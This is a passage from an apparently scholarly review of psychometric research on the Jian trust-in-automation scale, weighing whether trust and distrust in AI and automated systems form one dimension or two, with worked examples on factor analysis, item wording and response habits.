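| Satisfied user | 6 | 2 |
| Disappointed user | 2 | 6 |
| User with mixed experience | 5 | 5 |
| Occasional user | 4 | 3 |

Across these people the correlation is only about −.11, though none of them misunderstands the words. The newcomer has seen no sign of either quality, and the user with mixed experience gets good summaries from the chatbot but has caught it inventing references.

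The variance argument fails for the same reason. In the example, the words' trust ratings account for all the variation in their distrust ratings, which leaves nothing for a second dimension to explain. But across users, ratings of "dependable" account for only about 1% of the variation in ratings of "deceptive". The 10% limit that Jian and colleagues calculated applies to differences between words, not between people.

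Averaging also strengthened their correlations. Suppose each rating combines a meaning that everyone shares with an equal amount of personal variation, and that trust and distrust are exact opposites in the shared meaning. One person's trust ratings would then correlate with another person's distrust ratings at only −.5 across words. Averaging over 20 people in each group would bring the correlation to −.95. This makes sense in a study of what words mean, where personal variation is noise, but in a study of attitudes it removes the differences between people that the researchers want to explain.

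The second study is therefore good evidence that people use "trust" and "distrust" as opposites, at least for the words kept from the first study. It doesn't show how attitudes toward a real system are related, though they may be strongly opposed too. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which describes a newer questionnaire, reports a correlation of −.79 between trust items and distrust items across people, which is weaker than −.95 but still strong.

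### How the two-dimension view reached research on machines

Jian and colleagues also found that people associated similar words with trust in machines and trust in people. For automated systems, the five words most related to trust were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity", and the first three were also in the top five for people. They inferred that findings about trust between people might apply to automation. By that reasoning, automation researchers should have taken an interest in the article by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies when it appeared.

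Lee and See's 2004 review, the most influential in the field, cited neither the Lewicki article nor the Jian scale. Lee and See clearly knew the literature on organizations, since they cited five other articles from the same 1998 volume of the *Academy of Management Review* as the Lewicki article, including the one immediately after it.

Lee and See could describe mixed attitudes through functionally specific trust, which differs between the parts or modes of a system according to what each can do. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. This covers much of what Lewicki, McAllister and Bies meant by the facets of a relationship, but with several levels of trust and no separate distrust. Because Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capability, someone who trusts an almost perfect system a great deal could still count as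 distrusting it.

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) were the first within automation research to challenge the view that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. In *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, they statistically analyzed answers to the Jian scale itself and found separate trust and distrust factors.

Another challenge came from research on suspicion of information technology, some of it from the US Air Force, which had also funded the Jian scale. In a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Olson argued that researchers had neglected suspicion, particularly of information technology. Olson's supervisor, Alexander Barelka, then worked with Lyons, Stokes and colleagues on *Trustworthiness and IT Suspicion* (2011), which examined how suspicion relates to neighboring concepts. Lyons (2015) summarized the result in a slide presentation as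 "Trust, distrust, suspicion are orthogonal". In statistics, "orthogonal" usually means uncorrelated, which is a stronger claim than the two-dimension view requires.

Barelka also co-wrote a theoretical paper, *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, with Bobko and Hirshfield. It treats suspicion as a temporary state of mind, proposes a three-stage model, and lists questions for research on information technology. The paper established suspicion as a separate topic in human factors, whereas the Jian scale includes it only as one of the distrust items.

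Meanwhile, researchers on online business took up the claim from organizational research that trust and distrust are two dimensions. McKnight and Chervany's 2001 paper on definitions appeared in a book about trust in "cyber-societies", and a 2006 study examined whether trust and distrust were distinct among users of online banking. Dimoka's brain-imaging experiment with online sellers followed in 2010. These studies brought the two-dimension view closer to technology, though a person who distrusts an online seller mostly distrusts the people behind the website.

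Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in the short workshop paper *Distrust in (X)AI*, brought these lines of research together for explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users. They described the four combinations of high and low trust and distrust from Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, and connected them with the two factors that Spain and colleagues had found. They also searched a large computer science library for work on AI and got 280 results for trust and six for distrust.

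Scharowski and Perrig think the distinction between trust and distrust suits AI mainly because one system now does many different jobs, so a person might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to play chess. Lee and See could describe this as functionally specific trust. Scharowski and Perrig find the distinction sensible in theory but do not treat the matter as settled, warning that the two factors in the Jian scale could be an artifact of how its items are worded.

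Researchers still use the original conclusion. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people detecting undersea threats with an automatic system's help, used an adapted version of the Jian scale. It cites Jian, Bisantz and Drury's "experiments validating the measure" to justify treating trust and distrust as opposite extremes of one dimension. But those experiments produced the scale's list of items, and Jian and colleagues called for later researchers to validate it.

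## What factor analyses of the Jian scale have found

Researchers have run factor analyses of the Jian scale at least seven times since 2008 and found a trust factor and a distrust factor each time. However, only three of these analyses also tested a one-factor model on the same answers, and two of those three come from overlapping teams. Most of the evidence comparing the two models therefore comes from one large 2025 study.

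### The smaller studies

Spain and colleagues did the earliest analysis, which Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) describe in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale after each of three trials. Spain and colleagues reverse-coded the distrust items and fitted three models: one factor, two uncorrelated factors, and two factors that could correlate. The model with two correlated factors fitted best, which counts against both the one-dimension view and the claim that trust and distrust are unrelated.

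The sample was small for this purpose. A two-factor model of 12 items has 25 parameters: 12 loadings, 12 error variances and the correlation between the factors. Scharowski and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a sample should ideally have 20 observations per parameter, or 500 for this model. Spain and colleagues had at most 180 questionnaires, and three questionnaires from one student carry less information than three from different students.

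In 2023 Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues repeated the comparison with an AI that valued real estate. Two factors again fitted better than one, though the fit became acceptable only after they removed two items. Scharowski and colleagues point out that this AI always behaved in a trustworthy way. The study therefore could not show how people answer the distrust items when a system fails.

Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and*, translated the scale into Chinese. They ran an exploratory analysis on answers from 310 adults and a confirmatory analysis on answers from another 508. In the exploratory analysis, every item loaded on the expected factor, at .59 to .85. In the confirmatory analysis, the two-factor model had a CFI of .97 and an RMSEA of .05, which meet the strict cutoffs. They call it the best-fitting model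 but report fit figures for no other, so readers can't tell how much worse a single factor would have fit. They also name no particular system for people to rate, so respondents may have had different machines in mind.

Cai and colleagues say that their two factors replicate the structure of the English original, although Jian and colleagues had concluded that there was only one dimension. The Chinese team also averaged all 12 items into a single score, even though a two-factor result calls that scoring into question.

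Two other teams separated the factors. Wright and colleagues reanalyzed data from the US Army Research Laboratory. Yamani, Long and colleagues compared the Jian scale with another trust questionnaire in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024).

| Study | Who rated what | Models fitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and colleagues | 60 students, three times each; an automated monitoring aid | One factor; two uncorrelated; two correlated | Two correlated factors fitted best |
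| Cai and colleagues | 508 Chinese adults; no particular system | Two factors | CFI .97, RMSEA .05 |
| Perrig and colleagues | Participants in a study of a real-estate AI | One factor; two factors | Two fitted better, acceptably so without two items |
| Wright and colleagues | 91 people, 503 questionnaires; an autonomous teammate | Exploratory analysis | Two factors |
| Yamani and colleagues | 129 students; an imperfect automated alarm | Two factors under a general one | Trust and distrust only loosely related |
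| McGrath and colleagues | 270 people; AI applications in short written scenarios | Two factors, with "wary" on either | Better version: CFI .96, RMSEA .09 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 people, 2,970 responses; videos of a chatbot and a vehicle | One factor; two factors | One: CFI .887, RMSEA .157. Two: CFI .952, RMSEA .103 |

### The largest study

Scharowski and colleagues showed each of 1,485 US residents a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle. One system worked well and the other failed. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

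Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video, with "AI" in place of "system", which produced 2,970 responses. They also rated the risk from 0 to 100. The average rating was 39 for the safe vehicle, 89 for the dangerous vehicle, 8 for the accurate chatbot, and 46 for the inaccurate chatbot.

The one-factor model missed every cutoff, with a CFI of .887, an RMSEA of .157 and an SRMR of .085. The model with two correlated factors fit much better, with only one more parameter. Its CFI of .952 and SRMR of .051 met the cutoffs, but its RMSEA of .103 was still too high.

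The one-factor model fits the distrust items poorly. Trust items load almost equally well in the one-factor and two-factor models ("reliable" loads at .96 in both), so the single factor is more or less the trust factor. The item about underhand behavior loads at .48 on the single factor but at .68 on a separate distrust factor. Squaring these loadings gives the share of the variation in answers to this item that each factor explains, which is 23% for the single factor and 46% for the distrust factor.

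The two-factor model still has an RMSEA well above .06, so some items must be related in ways that neither factor explains. For example, people may rate "dependable" and "reliable" almost identically, whatever else they think of the system, because the words are near-synonyms. The trust items could also divide further into competence and intent, as Wildman and colleagues found for trust between people. A single factor fits even worse, so the study is stronger evidence against one factor than for exactly two.

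### How the videos changed both scores

The good and bad videos had almost equal and opposite effects on the average trust and distrust scores:

| Video | Trust score | Distrust score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| Vehicle, safe drive | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 |
| Vehicle, danger to a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 |

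Between the two chatbot videos, trust fell by 2.57 points and distrust rose by 2.50. For the vehicle, trust fell by 2.04 points and distrust rose by 2.05. Scharowski and colleagues report the effects as eta squared, the share of all variation in a score that a given difference explains. Whether the system was trustworthy explained 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% of the variation in distrust scores. Whether it was a chatbot or a vehicle explained about 1% or less.

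These averages look as the one-dimension view predicts. The sum of the two scores hardly changes from one video to the next, so you could work out a group's average distrust from its average trust. The bad chatbot made absurd mistakes but showed no obvious sign of bad intent, yet people gave it nearly as high a distrust score as the vehicle that endangered a pedestrian. At least in these videos, failure alone was enough to raise scores on items about deception and harm.

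Supporters of the two-dimension view can also explain the averages, because a video of a failing system gives viewers a reason to distrust it and no reason to trust it. To separate the two attitudes, researchers would need a system that does some things very well and others very badly, and none of the four videos showed one.

Individual responses follow the pattern less closely. Across all 2,970 responses, trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the −.95 that Jian and colleagues reported, but the two are not comparable because the older figure comes from ratings of words.

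The −.70 correlation also depends heavily on the mix of good and bad videos. Nearly two thirds of the covariance between trust and distrust comes from differences between the four groups' averages, as estimated from the published means and standard deviations. Removing those differences leaves a correlation of about −.46 among people who watched the same video. Two viewers of the same failing chatbot could therefore differ a good deal in trust and much less in distrust. Measurement error weakens both correlations somewhat.

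The one-factor model fitted poorly even though the study's design favored it. The videos pushed trust and distrust in opposite directions, so combining all the responses made the two sets of items look more like opposites than they do among people who saw the same video.

### Positive and negative feelings

Scharowski and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they felt ten positive and ten negative emotions while watching. The one-dimension view predicts that the two columns of correlations below differ only in sign, as it did for the behavior that Min and Zickar measured. The table gives the published correlations, along with estimates for people who watched the same video, worked out from the means and standard deviations in the same way as the −.46:

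| Feelings | Responses compared | Trust score | Distrust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | All | .41 | −.17 |
| Positive | Same video | about .41 | about −.09 |
| Negative | All | −.32 | .46 |
| Negative | Same video | about −.10 | about .31 |

Positive feelings correlated with trust at .41 but with distrust at only −.17. Among people who watched the same video, negative feelings were related to distrust but had little relation to trust. This fits the claim by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies that trust and distrust involve different emotions. The distrust score is slightly less reliable than the trust score, but the difference is far too small to explain why positive feelings correlate so much more weakly with distrust.

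These correlations are the study's strongest evidence for two dimensions because they involve answers to a different questionnaire. But they are not fully independent evidence, since the same people gave all the answers in one sitting. A habit of giving high ratings could again explain part of the pattern.

### The items "wary" and "familiar"

Two of the 12 items have been problematic in several studies. One is the distrust item "I am wary of the system". In a first draft of their paper, Scharowski and colleagues reported an exploratory analysis in which it loaded at .42 on the distrust factor and .46 on the trust factor. McGrath and colleagues found almost the same split. But in the Chinese version, the item loaded at .80 on the distrust factor and only −.19 on the trust factor.

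The English word "wary" may explain the split. A passenger can be wary of an automated car because she suspects the manufacturer of hiding defects, which is close to distrust, or because she is not yet confident that the car will brake, which is a lack of trust. People can also be wary of a system they trust strongly, as were the vigilant council employees whom Saunders and colleagues interviewed. The Chinese wording may be closer to suspicion, or the wording may matter less than the fact that the Chinese respondents had not just seen or read about a system that failed.

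McGrath and colleagues tested whether "wary" belongs with the distrust items or the trust items. The model fit better with "wary" among the distrust items (CFI = .96, RMSEA = .09) than among the trust items (CFI = .94, RMSEA = .11). However, each item in these confirmatory models may load on only one factor, so a model that places "wary" with distrust can account for its link to the trust items only through the correlation between the factors. This makes the correlation stronger than it would be with the other items alone, and trust and distrust look more like opposites.

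The other troublesome item is the trust item "I am familiar with the system". In the published study by Scharowski and colleagues, it loads at .49 on the trust factor, so trust explains about 24% of the variation in the answers, compared with 92% for "reliable". In the two scale-validation studies by McGrath and colleagues, its correlation with the total score was between .33 and .39, the weakest of all 12 items. People can know a system well because it has failed them many times, so these weak results are not surprising. In the video study, familiarity must also have depended on whether viewers had used chatbots or automated cars before, which a short video could not change.

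"Familiar" loads at .49 whether the model has one factor or two, so it is a weak item in both models and favors neither. "Wary" makes the two factors harder to separate, which counts against the two-factor model.

In their first draft, Scharowski and colleagues recommended leaving out both items. This raised the CFI of the two-factor model to .961, but the RMSEA was .110, slightly worse than the .103 they later reported for all 12 items. The two items therefore cannot be the main source of the remaining misfit. Scharowski and colleagues kept them in the published version because an analysis of individual items showed no major problems.

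### Why high internal consistency does not show one dimension

McGrath and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion from similar results. They asked 270 people to read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. An exploratory analysis of their answers gave two factors. They then ran a confirmatory analysis with another 270 people, who read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or an airline booking app that had treated its users fairly or unfairly. The unfair assistant, for example, put sponsored phone plans at the top of its list without saying so.

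The confirmatory analysis compared only the two models that differ in which factor includes "wary", so it can show which fits better but not whether one factor would have been enough. McGrath and colleagues describe the fit of both as adequate to good, although the models' RMSEAs of .09 and .11 exceed the .06 cutoff they cite.

They nevertheless recommend the scale as a measure of trust as a whole and calculate a single score. They argue that the scale's high internal consistency suggests that all its items measure a similar construct. Internal consistency is how similarly people answer the items of a scale, and it is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which was .94 for the 12 items after reverse-coding.

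Alpha cannot support this conclusion, because it depends only on how many items there are and how strongly they correlate on average. It does not reveal whether the correlations form one group or two. Suppose seven trust items and five distrust items each load at .8 on their own factor. The table shows what alpha would be for all 12 items after reverse-coding:

| Correlation between the trust and distrust factors | Alpha for all 12 items |
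|---|---|
| 0 | .84 |
| −.5 | .91 |
| −.7 | .93 |

Even if trust and distrust were uncorrelated, alpha would be above .80, which many researchers consider good, because the items within each group correlate so strongly. An alpha of .94 does suggest that trust and distrust are substantially related in these data, but that is also consistent with two correlated factors.

McGrath and colleagues also developed a short version of the scale that measures only whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. They selected items partly by how well each one correlated with the total score. Seven of the 12 items are about trust, so the total leans toward trust, and selecting items this way favors trust items. The short version takes less time and predicts people's intention to use a system about as well as the full scale. But it contains no distrust item, so researchers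 cannot use it to distinguish people who are new to a system from people who are suspicious of it.

### A general factor above trust and distrust

Even if two factors fit the data better than one, trust and distrust could still have something in common. McGrath and colleagues mention that both factors may depend on a higher-order factor, which would explain the correlation between them just as each factor explains the correlations between its items. Vocabulary and mental rotation, for example, are different abilities, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and many psychologists attribute this to general intelligence.

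For the Jian scale, a higher-order factor would be a general attitude for or against the system. A person with a favorable attitude would tend to have more trust and less distrust, but some things would affect only one of them. For example, a user who learns that a chatbot's maker sells personal data might distrust the chatbot more without rating its answers as less reliable.

The Jian scale cannot show whether there is a general factor above trust and distrust. If the trust and distrust factors correlate at −.70, a general factor with loadings of .84 for trust and −.84 for distrust would produce this correlation, because .84 times −.84 is about −.70. Loadings of 1 and −.70 would also produce it, but then trust would be the general factor and distrust would be partly separate from it. Every pair of loadings with this product implies the same correlations among the 12 items as two correlated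 factors without a general factor. All these models therefore have the same CFI and RMSEA, and a larger sample would not help distinguish them. A test of a general factor needs at least four lower factors, and the Jian scale has two.

The two sides can therefore accept the same statistical result and describe it differently. If the general factor loads equally on trust and distrust and they correlate at −.70, it explains 70% of the variation in each. A supporter of the one-dimension view could call the general factor trust and treat the other 30% as detail. If they correlate at −.46, as they did among people who watched the same video, the general factor explains only 46% and a single score leaves out much more. In either case, the part of distrust that the general factor does not explain is worth measuring separately only if it helps predict something else, such as how people feel or what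 they do.

That part of distrust may reflect the favorable wording of the trust items and the unfavorable wording of the distrust items rather than an attitude, as Scharowski and Perrig warned. Scharowski and colleagues list this possibility among their study's limitations. They still prefer two factors because theory gives reasons to separate trust from distrust, and they argue that the structure of a psychological concept rests more on theory than on statistics. But theorists disagree about whether trust and distrust are separate, so appealing to theory cannot settle what the second factor is.

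## How item wording and careless answers can produce a second factor

A questionnaire about a single attitude can yield two factors if people answer its favorable and unfavorable items differently. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, a 2024 brief from IEA, which runs international school assessments, reports that studies have flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering items with opposite meanings too similarly. Some of these respondents are not paying attention, but others read every item carefully and still give answers that look inconsistent after reverse-coding.

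### Careless answering

Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, describe careless respondents who read a few items, guess what the questionnaire is about and answer the rest in the same way, rather than at random. For example, a student who thinks a teacher is above average may mark 4 out of 5 all the way down the page, even for statements that criticize the teacher.

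Schmitt and Stults simulated 400 people answering 30 items, using correlations from three real data sets, and made 4, 8 or 12 of the items negative. For some of the simulated people they left the negative items unreversed, as if those people had missed the change of direction. With 5% careless respondents, the negative items mostly stayed scattered across several factors. With 10%, a clear factor of negative items appeared with all three data sets. They stress that the simulation shows what could happen and doesn't prove that real respondents behave this way.

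In the Jian scale the five distrust items come first, so someone who stops reading after three items has seen only statements about deception and suspicion. A satisfied user gives these items low ratings and may keep giving low ratings to "dependable" and "reliable". The table shows the effect in an invented sample where trust and distrust are exact opposites. Attentive people average 5 on trust items and 3 on distrust items, with a standard deviation of 1.2 (the values Schmitt and Stults used in their simulation). Careless people answer the trust items as if they were more distrust items.

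| Careless respondents | Correlation of two distrust items | Correlation of two trust items | Correlation of one of each | Factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .64 | .64 | −.64 | −1.00 |
| 5% | .64 | .68 | −.54 | −.82 |
| 10% | .64 | .71 | −.46 | −.68 |
| 20% | .64 | .75 | −.32 | −.46 |

If one respondent in ten answers carelessly, trust and distrust items that measure exact opposites form two factors that correlate at −.68. The effect is smaller when people are lukewarm about the system. If both kinds of item averaged 4, the factors would correlate at −.80.

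To check for carelessness, Scharowski and colleagues told participants which answer to give on two items and asked them about the quality of their own answers. They excluded 15 of 1,500 people, six for admitting to poor answers and none for failing the two instructed items. Few participants can therefore have ignored the text altogether. But a person who skims a list of similar statements may notice an instruction to give a particular answer, so these checks could miss the carelessness that Schmitt and Stults describe.

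### Misread items and the habit of agreeing

Attentive people can also fail to read a reversed item as the opposite of the others. Researchers reverse an item either by negation ("not reliable") or with an antonym ("unreliable"), and *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* lists overlooking the "not" as one cause of inconsistent answers. Respondents cannot make this mistake on the Jian scale, because none of its items contains a "not". However, they may be unsure what "underhanded" or "wary" means, and Scharowski and Perrig note that people misunderstand antonyms especially often in cross-cultural research.

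An item is also harder to answer when it describes the opposite of the respondent's state. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* gives the example of a tired person, who easily agrees with "I am tired" but has to think a little more to deny "I am fit". By the same logic, a satisfied chatbot user has to deny five distrust statements before reaching one to agree with, while a disappointed user finds those five easier. If harder items lead to more mistakes, satisfied users will make more of them on the distrust items and disappointed users on the trust items.

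Some people tend to agree with statements, and Schmitt and Stults mention two forms of this habit. Some people agree with everything. Others accept every description of a thing but reject statements that deny a description, so they would agree with "honest" and "deceptive" but not with "not honest". Both habits produce high ratings on all 12 items of the Jian scale, because every distrust item asserts something bad rather than denying something good.

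A habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content can produce exactly the same correlations as two factors. Suppose trust items and distrust items measure two factors that correlate at −.5, and each item has a loading of .8 on its own factor. Items of the same kind then correlate at .64, and items of opposite kinds at −.32. The same correlations arise if a single attitude explains 48% of the variation in each item and a habit of agreeing explains another 16%. The two influences add up for items of the same kind (.48 + .16 = .64) and partly cancel for items of opposite kinds (−.48 + .16 = −.32).

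The habit could also explain the correlations with emotions that Scharowski and colleagues found, which are otherwise good evidence for two dimensions. If positive feelings really correlated at .29 with trust and −.29 with distrust, a habit that added .12 to both would produce the observed .41 and −.17. For negative feelings, the habit would have to add .07 to correlations of −.39 with trust and .39 with distrust. Any two correlations can be split up like this, so the arithmetic is not evidence that the habit exists. But the habit would need to explain only about a tenth of the variation in each score.

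On average, though, respondents were more inclined to reject both trust and distrust statements than to accept both. If a person treats trust and distrust as exact opposites, their two scores add up to 8, and a habit of agreeing pushes the sum above 8. The average sum was about 7 in the four groups that Scharowski and colleagues studied, and between 7.0 and 7.3 in the experiment that Wright and colleagues reanalyzed, in which 20 people worked with an autonomous agent. People could still differ in how readily they agree, which would weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust, but the low sums suggest that something else also affects the ratings.

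Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, tested the Jian scale for response bias and found that ratings skewed positive. A skew that is the same for everyone changes the averages but not the correlations, so it would not create a second factor.

### Neutral respondents and extreme items

Kam, Meyer and Sun (2021), in *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items*, argue that when people with no strong opinion reject both kinds of statement, their answers are logical and not mistakes. A person of average height can truthfully deny being either tall or short. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot mediocre can deny both that it is reliable and that it is deceptive.

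Factor analysis assumes that a person midway between distrust and trust gives middling ratings, such as 4 for both a trust statement and a distrust statement, rather than 1 for both. A sample of satisfied users, disappointed users and newcomers who reject every statement therefore yields two factors, even if all three groups fall on one line from distrust to trust, with the newcomers in the middle.

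A related problem arises when the items are too extreme for most respondents. *When Two Factors Don't Reflect Two Constructs* (Spector, Van Katwyk and colleagues, 1997) used employees' answers about job satisfaction and simulated data to show that items differing in direction and extremity can produce two factors when there is only one underlying attitude. *Distorted correlations among censored data* uses two items about extraversion to explain why. The lowest rating on each item hides real differences between people. Those who rate "Am the life of the party" as very inaccurate may be shy or moderately outgoing, while those who give the same rating to "Am a very private person" may be moderately or very outgoing.

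The table applies this to seven invented users, spread evenly from strong distrust (−3) to strong trust (3). Their attitude alone determines every answer.

| Statement | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is somewhat dishonest" | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "It is fairly honest" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| "It lies constantly" | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
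| "It is perfectly honest" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The two moderate statements correlate at −1, but the two extreme statements correlate at only −.58. Two extreme statements of praise that received the same ratings would correlate at 1, so a factor analysis of extreme items would put praise and criticism on separate factors.

Several distrust items in the Jian scale are strong accusations, such as the one about causing harm or injury, while "dependable" and "reliable" are milder. Extreme wording on one side has a limited effect, since "It lies constantly" and "It is fairly honest" still correlate at −.89 in the table. The effect is much larger when trust and distrust ratings both bunch at the bottom of the scale, as they did in the video study. Distrust of the accurate chatbot averaged 2.31 and trust in the inaccurate one averaged 2.00, on a scale whose lowest rating is 1. Response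 scales that start at "not at all" make such bunching more likely.

### Items that fit people only near one point

Factor analysis also assumes that ratings of an item rise or fall steadily along the dimension. But some items describe people near one point on the dimension and not people on either side. Van Schuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, report that a factor analysis of such answers often yields an extra, artificial factor. They recommend using an unfolding model instead, which estimates the point where each item fits best.

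Someone who trusts a system completely would disagree with the statement "I would use this system but check its answers" because they see no need to check, and someone who distrusts it completely would disagree because they would not use it. The seven users above might rate the statement 1, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3 and 1. These ratings have zero correlation with their ratings of "It is fairly honest", so the statement would appear unrelated to trust in a factor analysis, even though a user's position between distrust and trust fully determines the rating.

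In the Jian scale, "I am wary of the system" comes closest to this. Someone who is certain that a system is a fraud may find "wary" too weak, which might be one reason the item fits neither factor well in some English-language studies. But people who completely distrust a system would very likely still call it deceptive or harmful, so this mechanism can't explain why the other four distrust items form a factor.

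### Wording, order and content in the Jian scale

With the Jian scale, researchers cannot tell these mechanisms apart from a real difference between trust and distrust, because the two groups of items differ in three ways at once:

| | Items 1 to 5 | Items 6 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Unfavorable to the system | Favorable to the system |
| Position | First | Last |
| Main content | Deception, hidden intent, harm | Confidence, dependability, reliability |

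Schmitt and Stults describe the same problem in a well-known questionnaire on stress at work, which measures role conflict (clashing demands) and role ambiguity (unclear duties). All eight conflict items describe something stressful, and all six ambiguity items describe something comfortable. If the items form two factors, the cause could therefore be the difference between conflict and ambiguity or the difference between stressful and comfortable wording.

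If item content explains the two factors in the Jian scale, the factors might be beliefs about intent and beliefs about performance rather than distrust and trust. The item "The system has integrity" partly tests this explanation. It is favorable but concerns intent, so it should group with the items about deception. In the 503 questionnaires that Wright and colleagues analyzed, it instead correlated at .77 to .81 with the items about confidence, security, dependability, reliability and trust, and at only about .3 to .46 with the five distrust items after reverse-coding. The harm item also grouped with the other distrust items, although people could agree with it simply because a system fails.

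These correlations count against intent and performance as the main explanation. But the test has a weakness, because respondents may take a machine's "integrity" to mean its structural soundness. The result is also equally consistent with an effect of item wording, an effect of item order, and two real attitudes.

Content can still affect how the two scores relate to other measures. Wright and colleagues compared both scores with how many errors people thought the agent made. In all four parts of the experiment, people who perceived more errors had significantly lower trust scores, but the link with distrust was significant in only one part. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that the distrust items measure something distinct. But two of the seven trust items are directly about dependability and reliability, and no distrust item is, so the trust score should correlate more strongly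 with perceived errors even if the distrust items measure nothing distinct. With only 20 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about .44 to be significant, so the two scores may differ only slightly in how strongly they correlate with perceived errors.

Questionnaires about attitudes to AI in general raise the same difficulty. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, confirmed a positive and a negative factor. The positive items cover benefits such as economic opportunities, and the negative items cover concerns such as unethical use and AI taking control of people. General trust in other people predicted more positive views of the benefits, while distrust of corporations went with more negative attitudes overall. A person can consistently believe that AI will create wealth and that companies will misuse it, so the two factors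 may reflect attitudes to different things rather than an effect of wording.

### The comparison with usability questionnaires

Researchers in other fields have dismissed the same statistical pattern. The System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, also yields one factor of favorable items and one of unfavorable items. Scharowski and Perrig report that Lewis and Sauro nevertheless recommended a single usability score, because there is no theoretical reason to separate the two. Scharowski and colleagues mention a similar decision about a questionnaire on how websites look.

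Scharowski and Perrig argue that two factors are a more reasonable reading of the Jian scale than of the System Usability Scale, because theorists since Luhmann have given reasons to separate trust from distrust. Nobody has proposed that usability and "unusability" are separate qualities with their own causes.

A researcher with a theoretical reason to expect two attitudes loses little by reporting two scores, and can combine them later. But finding two factors is weak evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. If mixed wording produces two factors even for usability, researchers should expect two factors from the Jian scale whether or not they are. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, say they cannot rule out that the reverse-scored items produced them.

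### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers can add a wording factor to the model. All 12 items load on a general attitude, and the five distrust items also load on a second factor that is uncorrelated with the first. This model always fits at least as well as the usual two-factor model, which is a special case of it. If trust and distrust correlate at −.7, for example, the general factor explains 49% of the variation in the distrust factor and the additional factor explains the other 51%. The 12 items alone can't show whether that 51% should be called "wording" or "distrust".

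To find out whether the additional factor reflects an answering habit, researchers need to measure that habit on an unrelated topic. They could ask the same people to rate favorable and unfavorable statements about their bank, for example. If people who give surprisingly high ratings to criticism of a chatbot also give surprisingly high ratings to criticism of their bank, the factor at least partly reflects the habit.

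Another model replaces the distrust factor with a habit of agreeing that affects all 12 answers equally before reverse-scoring. It has as many parameters as the two-factor model, so a researcher can compare their fit directly. But if all items of the same kind have equal loadings, both models imply the same correlations, as in the example with .64 and −.32. The comparison therefore depends on small differences in loadings among items of the same kind. None of the seven published factor analyses of the Jian scale reports a model with a wording factor of either sort.

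New items would give a clearer answer. Researchers could write statements that assert trust, deny trust, assert distrust and deny distrust:

| | Asserts | Denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | I have faith in the system | I have no faith in the system |
| **Distrust** | I suspect the system of deceiving me | I do not suspect the system of deceiving me |

If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, the two trust statements should form one factor and the two distrust statements another, since a newcomer, for instance, would have neither faith in the system nor suspicion of it. If the second factor comes from a habit of agreeing, the two statements favorable to the system should form one factor and the two unfavorable ones another. If people overlook the word "no" or "not", the statements that contain one should form a factor. Researchers cannot run this test on existing answers to the Jian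 scale because it has no items that deny trust or distrust.

Studies of other questionnaires show that rewording items can change the factors. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, compared four versions of a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. The original mixes favorable and unfavorable items, one new version had only favorable items, and the other two reversed different sets of items. The original split most cleanly into two factors. In the other versions, the factors correlated more strongly and some items loaded equally on both. Much of the original split therefore came from the wording.

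*Disentangling Wording and Substantive Factors in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale* used a questionnaire with favorable and unfavorable items on both religious and existential well-being. Among religious respondents, an item's loading on the factor for its subject depended partly on whether the item was worded favorably. Researchers could not detect such an effect with the Jian scale, because all its trust items are worded favorably and all its distrust items unfavorably.

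The effect of extreme wording needs its own experiment, which could follow the design in McPherson and Mohr (2005), *The role of item extremity in the emergence of keying-related factors*. They gave 277 people an optimism questionnaire in either its original wording or a more moderate one. A more moderate version of the Jian scale might replace "deceptive" with "not always open about what it does".

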